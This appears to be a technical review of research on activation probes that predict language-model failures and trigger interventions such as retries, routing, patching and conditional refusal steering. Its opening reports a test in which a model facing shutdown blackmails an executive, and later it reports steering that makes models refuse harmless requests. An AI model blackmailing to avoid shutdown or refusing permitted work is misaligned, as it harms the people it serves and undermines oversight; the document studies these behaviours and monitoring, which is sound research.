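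The last test used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, which the researchers extracted from short stories. The model played an email assistant that learns that it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The score for "desperate" rose as the story escalated, which seemed to predict blackmail. However, two transcripts shared their first 12,704 tokens, and only one went on to escalate. Their activations over the shared tokens were identical, because an activation depends only on the text so far. No probe could have told the two apart before the message where they diverged, although a probe might still estimate how likely blackmail is from a given point.

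Adding the "desperate" direction to the activations raised the blackmail rate from about 5 per cent to about 20 per cent. A random vector of the same size raised it to about 17 per cent, and directions for cats, weather, sports and geography also raised it. Most of the effect therefore came from disturbing the activations, regardless of what the direction represented.

Other studies have predicted behaviour and failure much more successfully. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, a linear probe on a model's written reasoning significantly outperformed every text-based method at predicting whether the final response would be unsafe. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports an AUC of 0.989 for predicting three steps ahead that an agent would fail at a simulated household task. The AUC was still at least 0.939 after the researchers removed all linear information about the step number.

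*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such figures. When researchers pool runs from many tasks, a predictor can get a high AUROC by recognising the hard tasks, even if it cannot tell a good run from a bad run of the same task. The activations in *Goal-Drift Probes* also predict which task the agent is doing with 83.4 per cent balanced accuracy, so difficulty may account for part of the score. However, according to the abstract, the signal carries over to task types held out of training, which is evidence against this explanation. Knowing that a task is hard is useful for choosing a model or a budget, but not for deciding which run of that task to interrupt.

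### An early error signal and three attempts to use it

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect solutions with wrong final answers. They used labelled solutions to 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.823 for sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed. The model's own confidence ratings, out of 5, averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

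At the end of the first written step, the probe already scored 0.787, while a word-count classifier applied to the same step scored 0.590. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals what it has detected. However, the activation also depends on the question, which was not part of the classifier's input, so some of the gap may come from information about how hard the question is.

They tested for this by sampling five solutions to each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong solutions scored higher, by 0.55 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.13 to 0.69 across the four models in the table. If the scores are roughly normal, 0.55 standard deviations corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below 0.953. So the probe detects something about the particular attempt, but much of its accuracy comes from distinguishing hard problems from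 easy ones.

Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways of using the signal to improve answers. One was steering. With ŵ as the probe's weight vector scaled to length one, they changed each activation to

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

Setting α = 1 removes the activation's component along the error direction, and larger values reverse it. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53 per cent to at most 56, then fell to 47 at α = 8. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 60 per cent to at most 64, which it reached at α = 8.

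Another was selection. They sampled up to 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 samples, the results were:

| How the answer is chosen | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56 | 72 |
| Lowest error score | 62 | 70 |
| Majority vote | 75 | 75 |
| Perfect choice | 88 | 91 |

The probe chooses badly despite its AUROC of 0.953 because the candidates are all solutions to the same problem. Whatever it has learned about the problem's difficulty doesn't help distinguish between them, so only its much weaker signal about each attempt is useful for choosing.

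They also had each model review and revise its answers. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points on both models. Revising only the wrong answers, which requires a perfect failure detector, raised it by 1 point. If both figures come from the same revisions, revision corrected one wrong answer per 100 problems and made four right answers wrong. No method of choosing which answers to revise could have gained more than that one point, because revision itself corrected so few wrong answers.

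Text monitors have the same problem. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found that a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 cut one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points when its warnings triggered interventions. Whether such interventions help depends partly on how often the agent fails without them.

### Does a failed patch show that the signal has no causal role?

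The remaining intervention was activation patching, which puts activations from one run into another. Yuan and colleagues used problems that a model solved only some of the time. They replaced the activations in a new attempt with those from a correct solution, or blended the two. For comparison, they also subtracted the error direction.

| Change to the activations | Qwen2.5-3B (% correct) | Qwen2.5-7B (% correct) |
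|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 33 |
| Replace with those from a correct solution | 35 | 33 |
| Blend in 30 per cent | 52 | 20 |
| Blend in 50 per cent | 0 | 7 |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65 | 47 |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 61 | 47 |

Their conclusion that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal" is stronger than the table supports. On the 3B model, averaging the original activations equally with those from a correct solution left no correct answers, while replacing them fully left 35 per cent correct. If the only problem were that the correct solution's activations contained no remedy, averaging should not have done more harm than full replacement. More likely, the average of two activations is unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Even full replacement is crude, because it also overwrites the activation's information about the current word and the stage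 of the argument.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. In its simplest example, a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both on the edge of the disc, gives the patched point (r, r), which is outside the disc at a distance of √2 r from the centre. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that the model does not normally use, so even a patch that works can be misleading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, points out that a failed patch does not prove that the patched variable is irrelevant.

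It would help to settle the matter if activations from one correct solution were also patched into another correct solution to the same problem. If accuracy collapsed there too, the patch itself would be destructive, and the original result would not be evidence about the error signal. Yuan and colleagues report no such test. Subtracting the error direction is gentler, and after this the 7B model's accuracy rose from 33 to 47 per cent. All the scores for that model are close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that it was tested on 15 problems and went from five correct answers to seven. A sample that small is not enough to show a benefit or rule one out.

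A null result from patching activations is more convincing when the same patch works elsewhere. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on judging its own answers to trivia questions. Scrambling the answer in the prompt nearly eliminated the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, reducing the sensitivity measure d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 is chance. Restoring the original middle-layer activation at the line break after the answer brought d′ back to 0.89. Probes could also predict the model's verdict at two later positions, but restoring those activations had no effect at any layer. Because the method worked at the line break, this is good evidence that the model did not rely on the information at the later positions, even though probes could read it.

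Patching can turn wrong answers into right ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tested this with two prompts for each question, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one for just the answer. The researchers replaced the last activation of the answer-only prompt with one from the reasoning. On average, 17 per cent of these patches produced the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and 28 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B.

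They then built a direction for each question by taking the average of the activations that had worked and subtracting half the average of those that had not. Rotating the last activation onto this direction raised mean accuracy over 25 tasks from 46 to 85 per cent for Llama and from 52 to 86 per cent for Qwen. Written reasoning reached 69 and 77 per cent respectively. But they needed the correct answers to build the directions, and when they averaged the directions over a task, the gain disappeared. Changing a single activation can therefore fix an answer, but this method works only for questions whose answers are already known.

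Attempts to reduce errors without using the answer have mostly failed, which supports the practical side of Yuan and colleagues' conclusion. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), steering along the direction of a probe for error propagation had no more effect than steering along random directions. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) found that a model's activations partly reveal whether its reasoning is correct, but that interrupting the reasoning with a question did not consistently improve its answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a similar gap between detecting and correcting errors in clinical triage.

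### Predicting which failures a repair would fix

If a repair works on some failures and not on others, it is natural to train a probe to tell them apart. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, point out that the usual label, a wrong final answer, covers three kinds of failure. They distinguish the three by sampling many continuations from successive points in a solution. In the first kind, the problem is beyond the model, and almost no continuation succeeds even from the start. In the second, a near miss, the model could still have reached the right answer from every point tested. In the third, one step ruins a solution that could have succeeded until then.

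Another attempt may well fix a near miss, but a problem beyond the model's ability needs a stronger model. On Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on final answers failed to flag 47 per cent of near misses and 81 per cent of solutions ruined by one step. A second probe that read the same activations but was trained differently ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order. The failures a probe catches therefore depend on how it was trained, and its AUROC for wrong answers does not show which ones it catches.

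Telling a model what went wrong may not help it much either. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a model retried 1,068 failed solutions and recovered 18.5 per cent with a diagnosis of the error, compared with 15.1 per cent without one. At most about 16 per cent of the failures had a correct opening worth keeping. For the others, the model had to start again on a problem it had just got wrong.

Kumaran and colleagues measured how well activations predict a successful repair. Gemma judged its own answer and could then give a second one. A probe predicted whether Gemma would call its first answer right or wrong with an AUROC of 0.986. Another probe, trained on the 856 wrong answers that Gemma went on to change, predicted which changes would be correct with an AUROC of 0.614. A combination of Gemma's stated confidence and output probabilities scored 0.475, so the activations did add useful information,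 but they predicted successful repairs far less well than they predicted the verdict. The probe did better on Qwen 2.5 7B, scoring 0.774 against 0.568 for the combination.

An alternative to a probe of this kind needs no access to activations. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) uses three statistical features of a model's repeated failed attempts at a problem to indicate which intervention could get the model to solve it. This requires several attempts at each problem, so a probe that did equally well after one attempt would need less compute.

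### Routing the case elsewhere

A signal that can't be used to repair an answer can still be used to decide when to refer the case to a person or another system, even if it plays no causal role in the model's reasoning. If a human expert nearly always gets the answer right, referral breaks hardly any correct answers, and P(rescued | h) is almost the same as P(Y₀ = 0 | h). A good failure probe is then close to the ideal trigger, and the limit is how many cases the expert has time for. At the other extreme, a fresh attempt by the same model rescues fewer cases because it tends to fail on the same problems.

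Routing a problem to a larger model prevents an error only if the larger model gets the problem right. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested routing with Gemma models of 1 and 12 billion parameters on 250 school mathematics problems. Their main signal was semantic entropy rather than a probe. They sampled ten answers from the small model, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the answers were spread across the groups. This predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but predicted whether the large model would fix them with an AUROC of 0.734. The small model got 62.8 per cent of the problems wrong, and the large model could solve fewer than a third of these.

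The weaker signal still helped. Sending the most uncertain 56 per cent of problems to the large model gave 52.8 per cent correct answers, compared with 43.5 per cent when the same number were chosen at random. It also beat sending every problem to the large model (48.4 per cent), because the large model got some problems wrong that the small one had solved. But drawing ten samples for every problem made the system an estimated 39 per cent more expensive than always using the large model. With five samples, it was slightly cheaper than always using the large model, and a probe that reads a single run would avoid most of the cost of sampling.

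Pishehvar and colleagues also describe a system that adds a probe trained on the right label, which is whether the large model succeeds where the small one fails. On synthetic arithmetic problems, adding the probe raised the AUROC from 0.733 with semantic entropy alone to 0.895. With 30 per cent of the problems going to the large model, accuracy rose from 57.7 to 61.5 per cent, which is only one more correct answer on the 26 test problems. On another set of synthetic arithmetic problems, a rule that counted digits and operations predicted the small model's errors about as well as semantic entropy did. The researchers report no comparison between the probe and such a rule.

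## When a probe triggers an intervention, how much of the gain is due to the probe?

When a probe triggers retries and the model gets more answers right, the improvement may come from the retries rather than from using the probe to choose which problems to retry. To find out, an experimenter has to vary what triggers the retries while keeping the retry procedure the same.

### Crossing triggers with actions

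The full design is a grid with triggers as rows and actions as columns. The actions might be retrying, giving a written warning, undoing the last step, or steering. Within a column, every trigger sets off the same action, with the same wording and the same limit on how often the action can occur.

| Trigger | When it fires | What the probe shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | On no run | Acting on the probe's alarms is better than leaving the model alone |
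| Always | On every run | Some runs are better left alone, and the probe spares enough of them |
| Random | On as many runs as the probe, drawn by lot | The probe selects better than chance |
| Fixed schedule | For example, at every fifth step | The benefit is not just that of regular interruptions |
| Entropy | When the next-token probabilities are spread out | Activations improve on the model's visible hesitation |
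| Text monitor | When a reader of the transcript raises an alarm | Activations improve on the text |
| Oracle | On exactly the runs that would otherwise fail | Not beatable: the gap is what a better trigger could add |

One column should contain an empty action: the program interrupts the model, adds no message, and lets it continue from the same point with a new random draw. A second run often ends differently from the first, so without the empty action an experimenter may credit a warning with rescues that happened by chance.

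If the program intervenes at most once and at a fixed point, such as after the first complete answer, the experimenter can score every trigger from two results per problem, one with a retry and one without. A trigger's score uses the result with the retry on problems where the trigger fires and the result without it on the rest. This doesn't work when the program can intervene repeatedly, because each intervention changes the text and activations that the trigger reads next. Kim, Mancenido and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning*, therefore generate fresh answers for every threshold they consider.

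### The break-even point

Let p be the share of runs that fail when nobody intervenes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those failing runs on which the trigger fires, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good runs on which it fires. When the trigger fires, the action rescues a share r of the failing runs and breaks a share d of the good ones. The change in the success rate is then

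gain = p·TPR·r − (1 − p)·FPR·d

The first product is the share of all runs that the policy rescues, and the second is the share that it breaks. Take p = 0.2, r = 0.3 and d = 0.25, so that out of 1,000 runs 200 would fail and 800 would succeed:

| Trigger | TPR | FPR | Rescued | Broken | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 60 | 200 | −14.0 |
| Random, on 26% of runs | 0.26 | 0.26 | 16 | 52 | −3.6 |
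| Text monitor | 0.8 | 0.1 | 48 | 20 | +2.8 |
| Probe | 0.9 | 0.1 | 54 | 20 | +3.4 |
| Oracle | 1 | 0 | 60 | 0 | +6.0 |

The probe fires on 180 failing runs and 80 good ones, so the random trigger is set to fire at the same rate, on 26 per cent of runs. Intervening when the probe fires beats doing nothing by 3.4 points, random firing by 7.0 and the text monitor by 0.6. The probe's incremental control is 0.6 points, because the text monitor is the best policy here without the probe.

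The formula also gives a condition for breaking even. If a share q of the flagged runs would have failed, the average gain per flagged run is q·r − (1 − q)·d. This is positive when

q > d / (r + d)

which is 45 per cent in the example. Random firing leaves q at the overall failure rate of 20 per cent, so it loses however rarely it fires. The probe raises q to 69 per cent. If a probe's score is an accurate probability of failure, d / (r + d) is also the best threshold for it.

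The formula assumes that r and d do not depend on the score, so flagged failures are as easy to rescue as other failures, and flagged good runs are as easy to break as other good runs. This may well be false. A probe might give its highest scores to problems far beyond the model's ability, which a retry will not fix. If the action rescued only 20 per cent of the failures flagged by the probe, the probe's gain would fall to 1.6 points, and the text monitor would be the better trigger even though the probe detects more failures. The formula is therefore useful for judging whether an intervention could plausibly improve results, but finding the best trigger requires running each one.

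### Accurate warnings that made agents worse

The critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested is a text monitor, a small language model fine-tuned on records of agents' steps. Its warnings did harm despite its high AUROC. When the critic estimated a probability of failure above 0.6, the program either undid the agent's last action (a rollback) or added a warning to the agent's context. The program could intervene up to three times per task.

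Their formula, p·r − (1 − p)·d, has no TPR or FPR because they measure r and d over all runs, whether or not the critic fired. Their r and d therefore equal TPR·r and FPR·d in the notation above. The formula is enough to decide whether to switch a system on, but not to tell whether a loss comes from a poor trigger or a harmful action.

On HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the three agents answered between 57 and 70 per cent correctly on their own, and no version of the intervention improved on that. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, every version did worse than no intervention. The intervention helped somewhat on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, where agents nearly always fail. The best version raised the Qwen-3-8B agent's success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent.

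Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks to estimate the break-even point. Their ALFWorld pilot gave r ≈ 12 per cent and d ≈ 56 per cent, so intervening should help when the agent fails more than 82 per cent of the time. The agent failed 89 per cent of the pilot tasks, and the full test showed a gain, but a smaller one than the pilot's estimates imply. At the full test's failure rate of 94 per cent, they imply a gain of about 8 points, whereas the four versions gained between 1.1 and 2.8. The agent had succeeded on only about one pilot task in ten, which left few successful runs for estimating d.

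They also held the action fixed and varied the trigger, which is the comparison that a probe needs. These are the results for rollback with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA:

| Trigger | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0 |
| Random, on 20% of steps | 48.3 |
| Random, on 50% of steps | 41.7 |
| Random, at the critic's firing rate | 49.0 |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0 |
| Critic, threshold 0.6 | 51.0 |
| Critic, threshold 0.7 | 54.0 |
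| Oracle | 64.7 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the critic scored 2 points higher than intervening at random at the same rate, but 6 points lower than never intervening. The 2-point gain may be noise, because the same critic scored 54.7 per cent at the same threshold in the main experiment. The threshold of 0.7 was the best of six tried on these tasks, and did about as well as a crude rule against intervening early.

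Vasudev and colleagues conclude that most of the harm comes from intervening at all, and that better prediction would help little. The oracle's score suggests that false alarms mattered at least as much. The oracle uses the same rollback, but beats doing nothing by 7.7 points because it leaves successful runs alone. In one batch of 100 HotPotQA tasks, the program intervened three or more times on 78, although the agent alone had succeeded on 58. The program must therefore have intervened on at least 36 tasks where the agent alone had succeeded. The critic's AUROC, measured on recorded steps, did not show that it would fire so often in use.

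The oracle's lead may be partly due to luck. Always choosing the better of two complete runs would have scored 68 per cent, 11 points above a single run, so simply running the agent again turns many failures into successes. Some of the rescues credited to rollback probably happened this way, and testing an empty action would have shown how many.

### A probe that chooses the next token

A probe can also choose what the program does after another trigger fires. For example, in the repair by Goel and colleagues that samples several next steps, the probe both triggered the repair and chose which continuation to keep. To measure how much the probe's choice adds, an experimenter keeps the trigger fixed and changes the selection rule.

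Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, ran such a test on the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B. They took 500 mathematics problems that the model solves only some of the time, and cut off one solution to each at a randomly chosen point of high entropy. Every next token with a probability of at least 1 per cent became a candidate, which gave about five per problem. They appended each candidate in turn, sampled 128 continuations and recorded the share that reached the right answer. The target for the probe was

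relative value = share correct after this candidate − average share correct over all candidates at that point

The best and worst candidates at a point differed by 7.3 percentage points on average. The probe is a linear regression on the activation at the candidate token. The version in the later test uses only 4 of the 2,048 numbers output by layer 17's multilayer perceptron, the part of the layer that processes each token separately.

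Yang and colleagues tested the probe on pairs of candidates from the same point in a solution whose values differed by at least 8 percentage points. Its AUC was about 58 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Ranking by the model's own token probabilities gave 51 per cent, and a probe given only the token's identity gave 52. Probes fitted to shuffled values stayed at about 50. Failure probes can have higher AUCs because they can score well by recognising hard problems, which cannot help here because both candidates continue the same unfinished solution.

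To test control, Yang and colleagues fitted the probe on 400 of the problems and generated two new solutions to each of the other 100. Every policy sampled the first 4,000 tokens normally, then could override the choice of token at up to 64 high-entropy points over the next 4,000. The researchers then sampled 128 ordinary continuations and measured how often the solution was correct.

| How the token is chosen | Correct (%) | Probe's lead in points [95% interval] |
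|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50.21 | 4.30 [0.60, 8.28] |
| Most probable candidate | 50.55 | 3.96 [0.63, 7.62] |
| Random candidate, all equally likely | 51.84 | 2.67 [−0.75, 6.22] |
| Candidate with the highest probe score | 54.51 | – |

The 4.30-point lead over ordinary sampling is evidence that the procedure as a whole works. But besides using the probe, the procedure excludes tokens with a probability below 1 per cent and ignores the model's probabilities when choosing among the rest. Choosing a candidate at random makes both of these changes without the probe, and it scored 1.63 points above ordinary sampling. The best estimate of the gain from the probe's ranking is therefore the other 2.67 points. The interval for that estimate includes zero, so the experiment does not establish that the ranking helped. It doesn't rule out a large effect either, and a test on more problems could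 show whether the ranking helps.

The probe's choices outperformed the most probable candidate, so the probe chose better than the model's output probabilities did. This fits the offline results, in which those probabilities hardly predicted a candidate's value. But always taking the most probable candidate did no better than ordinary sampling, so it was a weak baseline.

The probe did less well with fewer interventions. With a limit of 8 per solution, it scored 50.8 per cent, below random choice (51.6) and the most probable candidate (52.2). At 16 it was level with random choice, and at 32 it was 2.61 points ahead, again with an interval that included zero. It is plausible that the gain builds up over many interventions, because each choice has so little effect. In the offline data, taking the candidate ranked highest by the best probe instead of a random one raised the chance of success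 by about 0.3 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues picked the layer using results from all 500 problems, including the 100 test problems, which could have inflated the probe's measured gain. However, 61 of the test problems had no pair of candidates far enough apart to count towards the AUC. On those 61, the probe beat ordinary sampling by 4.70 points [0.65, 9.54], so the choice of layer probably does not explain the result. This check does not cover the comparison with random choice, which is the one that isolates the probe's effect.

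Random choice also differs from the probe because it doesn't consistently favour particular kinds of token. Any fixed scoring rule does, and this might change the model's style of reasoning for better or worse. A probe fitted to shuffled values would be just as consistent but would contain no information about which tokens lead to right answers. Yang and colleagues used shuffled values to check their offline results, and the same check during generation would strengthen the online ones.

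### When the action changes along with the trigger

Kim and colleagues studied how to interrupt a model whose reasoning has begun to rely on a stereotype. They used BBQ, a benchmark that asks each question in two versions. In the ambiguous version the right answer is that there is not enough information, while the other version supplies the evidence needed to answer. At each reasoning step t, a signal b(t) between 0 and 1 estimates how much the step relies on a stereotype. The program keeps a running total:

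S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + b(t) − k)

The system interrupts when the running total S(t) exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes the total shrink after steps with low scores, so only sustained or strong evidence triggers an interruption. One version takes its scores from the model's output probabilities, and the other from a language model that reads the latest step. Neither version uses activations, but the same rule would work with a probe's scores.

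With the model gpt-4o-mini, Kim and colleagues compared this trigger with a fixed schedule on 252 questions of each kind:

| Trigger | Correct, evidence supplied (%) | Correct, ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 92.1 | 94.0 |
| Fixed schedule | 82.9 | 95.2 |
| Language-model judge | 90.1 | 95.2 |

Where evidence was supplied, accuracy was 7.2 points higher with the judge's trigger than with the schedule, with 0.6 interruptions per question instead of 1. But averaged over the two kinds of question, accuracy with the judge's trigger was 0.4 points lower than with no intervention. When a separate model was the judge, instead of gpt-4o-mini judging itself, accuracy on both kinds of question was lower than with no intervention.

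The scheduled interruptions also asked the model to reconsider any unsupported assumptions, while the triggered ones named the suspected fault. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the timing from that of the wording. Adding two conditions would separate them, one that sends the specific message on a schedule and one that sends the general message when the judge triggers an interruption.

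Their results also show why a schedule is a poor substitute for random firing at a matched rate. A schedule that interrupted every five steps never fired on Gemma-2-9B, whose answers averaged 2.8 steps. It fired on 99 per cent of questions for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, where answers averaged 8.8 steps. A schedule therefore fires mostly on long answers, which may differ from short ones in how often they are wrong.

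To compare the two triggers at similar firing rates, Kim and colleagues varied the schedule's spacing on 504 questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B. At about the same rate, the judge's trigger gave higher accuracy and less bias than the schedule. On the full benchmark with the same model, the judge's trigger scored higher than the schedule on ambiguous questions (69.2 against 62.8 per cent) but lower on questions that came with evidence (64.7 against 67.0 per cent).

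Interruptions triggered by the output-probability signal did more harm. On questions with evidence, they turned 3,112 right answers wrong and 761 wrong answers right. The signal measures how strongly the model prefers the stereotyped answer to "not enough information", and that preference is also high when the evidence supports the stereotyped answer. One question stated that a son had been caught drinking and driving. When the model repeated this fact, the signal reached its maximum, and the interruption changed a correct answer to "not enough information". A better threshold could not have fixed this, because sound reasoning and prejudice both produce high scores.

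Interruptions can also stop a model from answering at all, since they use up its limited number of steps. Kim and colleagues leave unfinished answers out of their accuracy figures and report them separately. If unfinished answers were counted as wrong, the probability signal would lower the accuracy of the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by 2.3 points, rather than the apparent 0.1.

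A test of probes on tool use gave much better results, although it too changed both the trigger and the action. Agents often call a calculator or a search engine for questions they could answer unaided, and each call takes time and costs money. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on 900 tasks to predict whether a model would fail without the tool, using the activations of all layers at the last token of the prompt. On 2,250 new tasks, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models. Depending on the prediction, the program begins the model's response with a sentence saying either that it can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool, and the model continues from there.

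As with referral to an expert, this is a favourable case for a probe trained to predict failure, because the tool supplies what the model lacks. The averages over the six models, compared with the default prompt, were:

| Policy | Accuracy (points) | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: use tools only if necessary | −1.0 | −0.06 |
| Prompt: tools are expensive, use them sparingly | −8.4 | −0.46 |
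| Probe chooses the opening sentence | −1.7 | −0.48 |

The probe cut tool calls by 38 per cent. A prompt that cut about as many calls reduced accuracy five times as much as the probe did, mainly because it also discouraged calls on the hard tasks. On those tasks, accuracy fell by 11.1 points with the prompt and 0.8 points with the probe. On a separate set of search tasks, the probe's method cut calls by up to 56 per cent without reducing accuracy.

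These differences are large, but they are between two complete systems. A prompt leaves the decision to the model, while the other system decides with a probe and then enforces the decision with an opening sentence. The enforcement also affects the result. The Llama models partly ignored the sentence, and Sun and colleagues had to force the format of the answer to regain full control over the models' tool use. Isolating the probe's contribution requires keeping the opening sentence and changing only what selects it. Sun and colleagues also ran this kind of experiment, selecting the sentence by the model's stated confidence, the likelihood of its first token or its answer to a question put to it, but their headline figures come from the comparison with prompts.

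They also compared the probe with asking the model to reason about whether it needed a tool. Prompting for this reasoning cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent, because the model described tool calls but never produced valid ones. Outperforming a baseline that fails this way is weak evidence that a probe helps.

A text classifier would be a harder baseline to beat on these tasks. An easy calculation is 20 + 20 and a hard one runs into the trillions, so a rule that counts digits might choose well. The probe does more than separate easy tasks from hard ones, since its AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.96 within each level of difficulty. But each level mixes 15 kinds of task, from prime numbers to Morse code, and a classifier could also identify the kind of task from the text.

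### When the selected runs respond differently

The break-even formula assumes that an intervention has the same effect on flagged runs as on others. *What Am I Missing?* contains data that can be used to check this. In its experiments, a model pauses during a mathematics problem and writes a question about its latest step. A second copy of the model answers, and the first rewrites the step. The probe, a small neural network, reads the final-layer activation before and after the model writes the question, and predicts how often the model will reach the right answer after receiving a reply.

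That prediction is close to P(Y₁ = 1 | h), the chance of success with the intervention, and leaves out P(Y₀ = 1 | h), the chance without it. Easy problems therefore score high and hard ones score low, whether or not the question helps. The system also intervenes when the score is *low*. It samples several questions and asks the best one if the worst has a predicted success rate of 0.6 or less. It therefore uses the probe to detect failing runs, although the label describes what happens after the question is asked.

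The study compares three triggers: asking at regular intervals regardless of the score, consulting the probe at regular intervals, and consulting the probe only at steps that a separate text-based model has marked as weak. It groups the results by whether the model's majority answer was right or wrong beforehand, and by how consistent its answers were. Averaging over the levels of consistency gives:

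| Trigger | Wrong beforehand (% of treated runs) | Change in those (points) | Change in runs right beforehand (points) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 21.1 | +6.9 | −2.3 | −0.35 |
| Probe | 29.7 | +7.6 | −5.1 | −1.31 |
| Probe and weak-step model | 51.4 | +7.4 | −7.4 | +0.22 |

The selection succeeded in raising the share of treated runs that were wrong from 21 to 51 per cent. If the question had affected these runs as it affected runs in general, the gain would have been about 2.4 points. The actual gain was close to zero because the damage to right answers more than tripled. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points on the wrong runs and fell by 7.4 points on the right ones, so more than 50 per cent of the treated runs had to be wrong for any gain, and the selection only just exceeded that share.

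A likely reason is that a low score identifies runs in which the model is easily swayed. In these runs, a question that casts doubt on the model's answer is more likely to make it correct a wrong answer, but also more likely to make it abandon a right one. The study includes a similar explanation. However, the comparison between rows is imperfect because the experiment without the probe used only one of the three sets of problems.

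Some of the change would have happened even if the model had not been asked a question. A majority answer that was right in a handful of samples is sometimes right by luck, and it will be right less often when the model tries again. Wrong answers improve on average for the same reason. The probe fires where the model is uncertain, which is where this effect is strongest, so the effect may explain part of the extra damage. Regenerating the same steps without a question would measure it.

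Two probes could instead estimate the effect of the intervention directly. During data collection, the program would ask its question on a random half of the runs. One probe would learn to predict success from the runs with the question, and the other from the runs without it. The difference between their predictions estimates the gain for each new run, and the program would ask the question only when that difference is positive. Even if both probes are accurate, their difference can be mostly noise, so this method needs more data than predicting failure does. The resulting trigger still has to perform better than one that fires at random at the same rate.

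## Does steering only when a probe fires work better than steering all the time?

Steering all the time damages answers that needed no change. A *gate*, a rule that uses the activations to set how strongly to steer, is meant to reduce that damage. Saving compute is not a reason to use one, since adding a vector to every activation takes almost none. As with retries, the test is to change only the gate and keep the steering direction fixed.

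### What constant steering damages

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a "refusal" vector to seven chat models. In one of them, Hermes 2 Pro, this raised the refusal rate from 19.3 to 98.0 per cent for harmful requests, but also from 1.0 to 91.8 per cent for harmless ones. With the vector added, another model refused to name two countries that use the euro.

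Constant steering can also change behaviour that has no obvious link to the target. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on three models and measured nine aspects of safety. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political answers by up to 25 per cent to the right in some cases and 28 per cent to the left in others.

### One formula for the gated methods

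The main conditional methods all fit one formula, in which g(h) is the gate:

h′ = h + α·g(h)·v

| Method | Value of g | When the program computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant steering | 1 | Never |
| CAST | 0 or 1 | Once, on the prompt |
| ASA | −1, 0 or 1 | Once, at the prompt's last token |
| DSAS | Anything from 0 to 1 | At every token and every steered layer |
| GAPS | The CAST or DSAS gate, times 0 or 1 for each number in the activation | At every token |

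### Gates that act once per prompt

CAST (conditional activation steering) is the method of Lee and colleagues. They collected activations for 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and took the direction along which these varied most as the *condition vector* c. The program then measures how closely a new prompt's activation h lines up with c:

s = |h·c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖), with g = 1 if s > θ and g = 0 otherwise

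This is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c. In practice, the method also applies a tanh function to the projection. A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold θ and whether to fire above or below it. If the condition holds, the program adds the refusal vector at every later token. The results on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones include these:

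| Model | Harmful refused: unsteered / constant / CAST (%) | Harmless refused: unsteered / constant / CAST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 98.0 / 83.3 | 1.0 / 91.8 / 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 100.0 / 90.7 | 0.0 / 96.4 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 / 77.1 / 69.8 | 0.6 / 46.0 / 1.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 84.4 / 86.7 | 3.0 / 80.6 / 3.2 |

Lee and colleagues report no random gate, but their figures imply how one would do. A gate that acts once per prompt gives each prompt either the steered or the unsteered model. If a random gate fires on a share f of prompts, then on average

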